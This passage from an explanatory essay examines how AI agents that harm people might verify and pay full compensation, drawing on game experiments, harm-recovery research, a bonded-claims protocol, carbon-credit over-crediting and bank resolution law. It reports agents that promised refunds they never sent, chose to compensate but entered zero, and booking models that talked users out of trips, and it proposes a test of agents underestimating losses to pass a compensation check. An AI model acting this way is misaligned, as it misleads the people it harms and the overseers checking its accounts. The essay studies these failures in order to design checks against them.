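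Some of the repeated defections may have been mistakes. In one record, Claude transferred 2 points as a gesture to rebuild trust and proposed that both players choose "OptionA" so that they would do better, but OptionA was defection. Both copies chose it, and both did worse than if they had cooperated. A model that misreads the game can break a promise without meaning to, and its partner loses as much as it would from a deliberate defection.

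Mistral also sometimes selected the option to compensate and then entered an amount of zero. It did this in all 30 cases in which its partner had exploited it, so it owed nothing. But a log that recorded only the option selected would have counted all 30 as payments.

Ufeoshi and colleagues warn against concluding that payment causes cooperation. The agents chose whether to pay and how much, so whatever made an agent pay may also have made it cooperate. GPT-5.5 paid 29 times and failed to pay only once, so there is almost nothing to compare its payments with. Researchers would have to assign the amounts at random to find out what effect a payment has.

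The experiment has two further limits as a test of a no-worse-off rule. The researchers assigned the first defection, so the agents were answering for something they had not chosen to do. The payments also had no effect on later scores, because the experiment ended after the next choice. An agent that noticed this could have been generous without losing anything, so agents may be less willing to pay than the results suggest.

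Finally, no agent in this game could defect, compensate its partner fully and still come out ahead. In the conventional and mild settings, defecting against a cooperating partner lowers the agent's penalty by 2 points and raises the partner's by 8. An agent that pays back all 8 ends with a penalty of 8, instead of the 2 it would have had by cooperating. In the harsh setting, the gain and the loss are both 5, so an agent that pays in full ends up where it would have been by cooperating. The night deliveries, by contrast, leave the firm with 60 after it has paid both neighbours. An agent has a reason to harm people and then pay them in full only when a surplus like this remains.

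### Repairing damage on a computer

When a software agent causes harm, it often needs to repair the damage rather than pay money. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied what an agent should do after damaging a computer system. In their main example, an agent installs a routine update without knowing that attackers have taken over the vendor's server, and the computer joins a network that attacks other machines. The agent could disconnect the computer, remove the malicious program, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and start again.

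To find out what people want from a repair, the researchers used a language model to write 775 scenarios and a range of recovery plans. They first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans and explain their choices. From the answers they drew eight criteria:

- how thoroughly the plan deals with all the harm
- how well it focuses on the core problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly the agent can carry it out
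- how well it prevents the problem from happening again
- whether it avoids new harms
- how well it communicates what happened
- how far it respects the user's choices

A larger group then made 1,130 comparisons using these criteria. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if they were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence. Some criteria mattered more in certain situations, such as communication and respect for the user's choices in scenarios about mental health support.

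But people often disagreed. Two people rated each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct way to recover, and that future work should give more weight to individual priorities. For a no-worse-off rule, this is another reason to ask the person harmed, because a plan that most people prefer may leave out what matters most to her.

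The researchers trained a second model on these judgements to choose among an agent's recovery plans, and tested it on 50 tasks such as recovering files and stopping malicious programs. Human judges preferred its results to those of the unaided agent by 120 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons. Its lead over an agent that chose plans using the written criteria was 45 points, or about 56% of comparisons. The improvement also held when the underlying agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

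These results suggest that agents can learn to make repairs that people prefer, but they do not show that the repairs are complete. The study's definition of a safe state requires the agent to undo the harm only as far as possible, so someone whose files are gone for good may still be worse off. The people comparing the plans were also not the victims. A bystander may reasonably prefer a quick, narrow repair, but such a repair also helps an agent keep its costs down. If the delivery agent learned from such judgements, it might stop the vans promptly and never pay Ana for the nights she had already lost.

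Li and colleagues assume that something else has already detected the harm and told the agent to repair it. Their agents neither profit from the harm nor spend their owner's money repairing it, so they have no reason to hide it. The study is therefore a better guide to how agents repair accidental harm than to how they behave when they expect to gain from causing harm.

### A more direct test

These studies suggest that many models will pay something after causing harm, though often too little, and that some will repeat the harm right after paying. None of the studies tests whether an agent will harm someone because it expects to pass a compensation check afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues' booking models, which learned to talk users out of trips the models could not book, but those models were optimizing for approval and had no compensation rule to satisfy.

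An experiment based on Ana and Ben's street could test this directly. The agent would manage deliveries for a firm and decide for itself whether to run the vans at night. The researchers would know that Ana loses 30 and Ben 10, but the agent would have to estimate this from complaints and noise readings. They would then assign each run at random to one of five sets of instructions:

1. The agent must maximise profit, with no rule about harm.
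2. It must not harm either neighbour.
3. It may harm them if it promises full compensation.
4. It may harm them if full compensation reaches them by a fixed date.
5. It must obtain their agreement first.

Comparing the second and fourth conditions is the most informative. If agents keep to the ban but start the deliveries when payment is allowed, the option of paying has led them to cause harm they would otherwise have avoided. That is not necessarily bad, since both neighbours may be fully compensated, so the researchers must also compare what Ana and Ben actually have at the end with the agent's accounts. If Ana is at 50 in the accounts but really at 40, the agent has passed the check but broken the rule. Comparing the third and fourth conditions would show how many payments depend on somebody checking that the money arrived.

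The researchers could also give the agent one loophole at a time, such as letting it choose the baseline or the date on which it measures the harm. An honest agent will sometimes underestimate Ana's loss, but it should overestimate it about as often. If the agent's errors nearly always favour the firm, and favour it more when the agent has more freedom, that would be good evidence that the agent is exploiting the rule.

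Such a test would need many more runs than the vending simulations. Researchers would need about 200 runs under each set of instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, a rise in evasion from 10% to 20% of runs. They would also have to make the harm believable, because an agent that thinks Ana is imaginary has little reason to pay her. Anthropic's Project Deal used real belongings and small budgets, and a similar market could include minor losses that participants had agreed to risk. The agents would then owe money to real people, although those people would know they were in an experiment.

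## Verifying that a payment is real and sufficient

Suppose the delivery agent reports that it has paid Ana 45 for her loss of 30, which would put her 15 above the baseline. Someone who works through six checks in order may find that she is 15 below it.

| Check | False payment it catches | What is left of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent send it? | 5 that it has only promised | 40 |
| Did it reach Ana? | 5 that went to her landlord | 35 |
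| Did the firm take it back? | 8 recovered through a surcharge on her parcels | 27 |
| Would it have come anyway? | 12 for a discount that every customer gets | 15 |
| Does it cover the loss? | A payment of 15 for a loss of 30 | 15, which is 15 too little |
| Who says so? | A loss of 30 that only the agent has estimated | Unknown until somebody else measures the loss |

### Following the money

The agent's own log is poor evidence that it sent a payment. Some models in the experiments described earlier promised refunds they never sent, or chose to compensate but entered zero as the amount. Even an accurate log can be ambiguous. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which proposes that agents prove each action respects an agreement before taking it, gives the example of a hotel booking. A record marked "booked" may mean that the hotel issued a confirmation, or that it is still holding the room. Similarly,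 "paid" may mean that the agent gave the instruction to pay, that the bank sent the money, or that Ana received it. Since only what Ana receives counts, the verifier needs a bank record that the money reached an account she controls.

To check whether the firm took the money back, the verifier must compare Ana's prices with those of similar customers on streets without night deliveries. If the agent adds 1 to the price of each parcel sent to Ana's address and she orders eight, she has returned 8 of her compensation. The comparison can reveal this without blaming the agent for a rise in fuel costs. It fails if the firm raises everyone's prices to pay for the compensation. Ana's share of that increase is tiny if the firm has thousands of customers, but not if it serves only her street.

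A bank may also charge a fee, or the payment may reduce a welfare benefit that depends on her income. The agent should pay enough to leave her with 30 after these losses.

### Whether the benefit would have come anyway

Additionality is the requirement that a benefit counted as compensation would not have happened anyway. Cash usually meets it, because the firm would not otherwise give Ana 30. Other benefits are harder to judge. Suppose the agent pays the city to plant trees on Ana's street, and the trees are worth 12 to her. If there was a 75% chance that the city would have planted them anyway, the agent has improved her position by only 3 on average. Nobody can observe what the city would have done, so the agent can assume whatever makes its contribution look largest.

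The carbon credit market has this problem on a large scale. A credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The developer of a forest project forecasts how much forest would disappear without protection, and earns credits if less disappears. Developers can claim more credits if they forecast more destruction, as the researcher Thales West points out in Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*.

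West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, tested such forecasts for projects in six countries. For each site, they built a comparison, called a synthetic control, from unprotected areas that together had lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. They used later losses in the synthetic control to estimate what would have happened at the site without the project. Only six of the 26 sites they could assess showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough data, developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.5 million of these (6.2%) represented real reductions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

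Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, said that the version published in *Science* should be retracted or heavily revised. The critics included an employee of Conservation International and a member of an advisory group at Verra, the organisation that certified the projects, but some of their objections are strong. For one project in Congolese rainforest, three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. The *Science* study also left out distance to roads, an important predictor of deforestation.

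Another objection concerns the satellite data. If satellites detect a share D of real clearing and wrongly report a share F of standing forest as cleared, then

measured difference between two sites = (D − F) × true difference.

Mitchard and colleagues cite a study of drier parts of Africa in which D was 0.19 and F was 0.08. A project there that stopped all deforestation would appear in the data to have stopped only 11% of it. In wet tropical forests, where detection is much better, the data would understate the benefit by about 17%.

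They also found calculation errors, including a comparison of the real reductions with the credits developers had forecast rather than the smaller number they had received. Correcting the errors raised the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which still left more than 90% unsupported. Verra separately objected, in its *Response to New West et al. Study in Science Magazine* (2023), that the 24 projects in the published version were too few to judge all 93 on its register.

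Later research mostly supports the claim that developers received far too many credits. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six independent evaluations covering 44 projects and reports that developers claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations justified. Developers' choice of comparison areas and models explained the gap, but the choice of forest data did not. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* argues that hidden differences between protected and unprotected forests cannot explain the gap either, although it could test this for only 23 projects.

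West also co-wrote the 2026 synthesis, so it is not a fully independent check on his earlier work. But Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 52 projects without him in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, and they also found significant reductions in only a minority of project units. According to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*, 19% achieved what their developers had reported.

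A project with too many credits may still have protected forest. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that four in five of the 44 projects protected forest, and that nine projects accounted for much of the excess credits. Likewise, the agent's trees may really benefit Ana but be worth much less than the agent claims.

Many carbon credits from projects outside forestry also fail to represent real reductions. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, reviewed studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that less than 16% of their credits represented real reductions. The share was 68% for projects that destroyed HFC-23 (an industrial waste gas), 25% for avoided deforestation and 11% for efficient cookstoves. The review found no significant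 reductions from wind power. Wind farms can earn money by selling electricity, so investors may well build them without credits.

Swinfield and colleagues think assessors must have no conflict of interest and a restricted choice of methods, but that this is not enough. They also want assessors to compare each project's results with a credible alternative afterward. This can work for dozens of forests but is much harder for one street, where a verifier may find no good comparison. The agent should therefore pay Ana in cash unless she asks for something else, and should get credit for a public improvement only if the city had clearly decided not to pay for it.

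### A bond that pays for what repair leaves

Once the verifier knows what Ana really received, it has to compare that with her loss and make sure there is money for any shortfall. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their bonded scheme, called Recourse, to do both for software agents. It sorts the effects of an agent's actions into three classes:

- **Reversible effects** have a reliable way to undo them, such as restoring an earlier version of a file.
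- **Compensable effects** may leave a loss after repair, but the parties can limit and measure it.
- **Excluded effects** have no credible limit or repair. Besides the data leaks and irreversible transfers already mentioned, they include effects in the physical world, and the scheme leaves them to strict approval beforehand.

Noise in Ana's bedroom is a physical effect, so Recourse would not cover it. But a designer could still use Recourse's bond and order of work on her street.

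Before the agent acts, a contract must fix the type of action, what it may affect, the repair procedure, the losses covered, the payout formula, the bond, the evidence required and the deadlines. The system allows the action only if

bond ≥ open exposure + maximum payout for the new action.

Open exposure is the most the operator might still have to pay for earlier actions. In the example database contract, the maximum payout is $1,000 and the bond is $10,000. If nine earlier actions could each still cost $1,000, the agent may take one more. After that, it has to wait until a claim closes or the operator adds money.

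Suppose an agent with this contract is cleaning up one section of a customer's database and deletes 5,000 records it should have kept. The record counts and rates below are invented, but the steps follow the protocol.

1. The software that connects the agent to the database signs a record of what the agent deleted, including the state of the database before and after.
2. The repair program restores a backup. It recovers 4,600 records and leaves the database offline for 30 minutes.
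3. The repair program signs a second record, which says that 400 records are still missing.
4. The contract pays $1 per missing record and $5 per minute offline, so the customer claims 400 + 150 = $550.
5. If the evidence is good enough and nobody challenges the claim in time, the bond pays the $550. A dispute goes to an arbitrator.

If the repair program produces no valid record by its deadline, the contract freezes the bond and applies a default rule or sends the case to arbitration. The operator therefore can't avoid a claim by failing to report the repair.

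The protocol checks that the customer gets what the contract promises, which may be less than the loss. If the missing records were worth $3 each to the customer, the loss would be at least $1,200, and a payment of $550 would leave the customer well below the baseline. Automatic settlement also doesn't cover deletions outside the agreed section of the database. A no-worse-off rule should still make the operator liable for such losses, because otherwise an agent could reduce what its operator owes by straying further from its instructions.

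Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the protocol with simulated database faults. Compared with a system that only authorised actions and repaired damage locally, it reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8%, plus or minus 12.6 percentage points. This is a relative reduction. One set of runs shows where it came from:

| | Permission and local repair | Recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before repair | 6,796 | 5,464 |
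| Repaired | 1,796 | 1,796 |
| Paid from the bond | 0 | 1,198 |
| Left uncompensated | 5,000 | 2,470 |

Uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 units. Just over half of this reduction, 1,332 units, came from refusing some actions, and the rest came from payments. The bond covered only about a third of the harm that remained after repair, so the test does not show that customers ended up no worse off.

An ordinary escrow service, in which one trusted company holds the money, produced the same losses, as expected, because the researchers gave it the same payout rule and the same faults. Recourse differs in using a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that no single company can keep the money or block a challenge. But at one set of assumed prices, settling an undisputed claim on the ledger would cost $278, more than a quarter of the $1,000 maximum. For Ana's claim of 30, an independent escrow account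 seems the better choice.

The bond must also be large enough to cover many claims at once. In the simulation, a bond of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. On Ana and Ben's street, a bond of 40 covers one month of noise. If the firm uses the same agent on 20 similar streets and a faulty update sends vans down all of them, the firm needs a bond of 800.

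### Who reports the harm

Recourse grades evidence by who can vouch for it.

| Level | Who vouches for the record | How the claim proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone, by replaying the action from public data | Settles automatically unless challenged |
| 1 | The company that provides the database or other service | Settles automatically unless challenged |
| 2 | Software run by the agent's operator | Goes to arbitration |
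| 3 | The person making the claim | Follows the contract's default rule |

In tests on a local database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service, the system produced only Level 2 evidence, because the operator controlled everything. Real service providers would have to sign records before most private claims could settle automatically.

The grades make sense for deleted records, which someone other than the claimant can count. They are less suitable for Ana's sleep, because only she can say how tired she was and her own account is Level 3, the lowest grade. A verifier who waited for Level 1 evidence would leave her uncompensated.

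Automatic settlement also depends on someone having a reason to look for false claims. The party making a claim puts up a deposit b, and a challenger puts up a deposit of γb. A successful challenger wins b, and an unsuccessful one loses γb. If checking costs c, a challenge is worthwhile only when the chance that the claim is false is above

p* = (γ + c/b) / (1 + γ).

Suppose the firm had to put up a deposit to support its statement that Ana is back at 50, and a night of noise measurements cost 20. If both deposits were 20, p* would be 1, so nobody would gain by checking even if the statement were certainly false. With deposits of 200, p* would be 0.55. The deposit should therefore depend on the cost of checking the statement as well as the size of Ana's payment. A smaller γ also encourages challenges, but makes frivolous ones cheaper.

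When nobody challenged inflated claims in the simulation, losses rose to about five times their usual level. When colluding challengers controlled half the disputes, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims. So in Ana's case, a neutral person should investigate even if no outsider expects to profit from doing so.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) separates facts that a machine can confirm from judgements about harm. Under its proposal, people who want an agent to run and people who object both contribute a special currency, and the balance of support decides whether it runs. Hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing power it used, but an auditor or a court-like body has to decide whether it harmed anyone. That decision can be challenged and appealed. If a finding of harm is upheld, the operator's bond goes to the people found to have been harmed,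 but only those who objected beforehand.

Paying only on an independent finding stops people from triggering a payout just by complaining. Paying only people who objected is much harder to reconcile with a no-worse-off rule. Suppose Ana objects by contributing 2, Ben does nothing and the bond is 25. If the deliveries go ahead, Ana loses her 2 and another 30 to the noise, then receives the whole bond, which leaves her at 43. Ben stays at 40. The operator also owes nothing beyond the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits. A no-worse-off rule should keep the independent finding but fully compensate everyone harmed.

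Chandra and colleagues recognise that their system suits cases with a clear outcome, such as whether an electricity grid stayed up, but not harm that is diffuse, delayed or contested. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a similar limit on automatic remedies. A program can trigger a refund only if the records show that something went wrong, and can pay it only if the money is available. If the records look the same whether or not something failed, the parties must find more evidence or accept the risk. The refund program can also fail, so the designer has to check it too.

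An outside auditor may not solve the problem. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles argued in *Science* that outside auditors cannot guarantee that carbon credits are genuine, as reddmonitor's *Caveat emptor* reports. Verra rejects much of their evidence in *Beyond the Headlines*, and Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reports similar objections from the auditors' trade body. But projects normally need an audit before they receive credits, so auditors must have approved many of the excess credits that later studies found. Ana's assessor has a reason to be lenient if the firm chooses and pays them, so a public body should choose the assessor and the firm should pay the fee whatever the result.

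### An independent valuer in bank failures

European law has a no-worse-off rule for failing banks. When a large bank is failing, the authorities can take control of it, cancel its shares and some of its debts, and sell it so that customers can keep using their accounts. Under the "no creditor worse off" rule, no shareholder or creditor should lose more than they would have lost in ordinary insolvency proceedings. An independent valuer later estimates what those losses would have been. Anyone who lost more is entitled to the difference, which comes from a fund that banks pay into.

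The authorities used these powers on the Spanish bank Banco Popular in June 2017. They sold it to Santander for a token price, and its shareholders and the holders of some of its riskier bonds lost their investments. The accounting firm Deloitte then estimated that these investors would have done no better if the bank had entered insolvency that day. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body responsible, invited them to comment and decided in 2020 that it owed them nothing.

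Some investors challenged the decision in court, arguing that Deloitte was not independent because it had also valued the bank before the sale. They also disputed its assumptions about insolvency. The EU's General Court rejected their case in 2023. A designer could still avoid the objection about independence by choosing a valuer who had no part in the original decision.

The result depended largely on the baseline. The investors had lost a great deal compared with their position before the bank failed, but nothing compared with insolvency. Insolvency is a reasonable baseline for a bank that can no longer pay its debts, but it would be a poor model for Ana's case, because her street was quiet until the agent acted. If the firm could tell the valuer to assume that a rival would have run night deliveries, the valuer might honestly find that she had lost nothing.

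### What records can settle and what Ana has to say

For Ana's street, a verifier can establish most of the facts about the payment without asking her. Bank records show how much money arrived and when, the firm's invoices show whether it raised her prices, and an escrow statement shows whether money is available for further claims. The van log and a noise meter outside her window show which nights were loud. The verifier should get these records directly from the bank, the escrow holder and the meter's operator, not from the agent.

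To find out how much the noise mattered to Ana, an independent assessor should ask her how she slept, what she gave up and whether the payment was useful, before telling her what the agent estimated. The assessor can then compare her answers with the log. If she reports 18 bad nights and the log shows vans on 20 nights, her account is credible. If she reports bad nights when no van came, the assessor should ask about them before rejecting her claim, because the log may be incomplete or she may still have been recovering.

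The assessor should also ask about losses nobody thought to record. Ana may have stopped inviting her sister to stay, or turned down a job that required an early start. If she doesn't reply, the agent should not gain from her silence, so the verifier should keep any disputed money in escrow and mark her position as unknown, even if every record shows that the agent paid.
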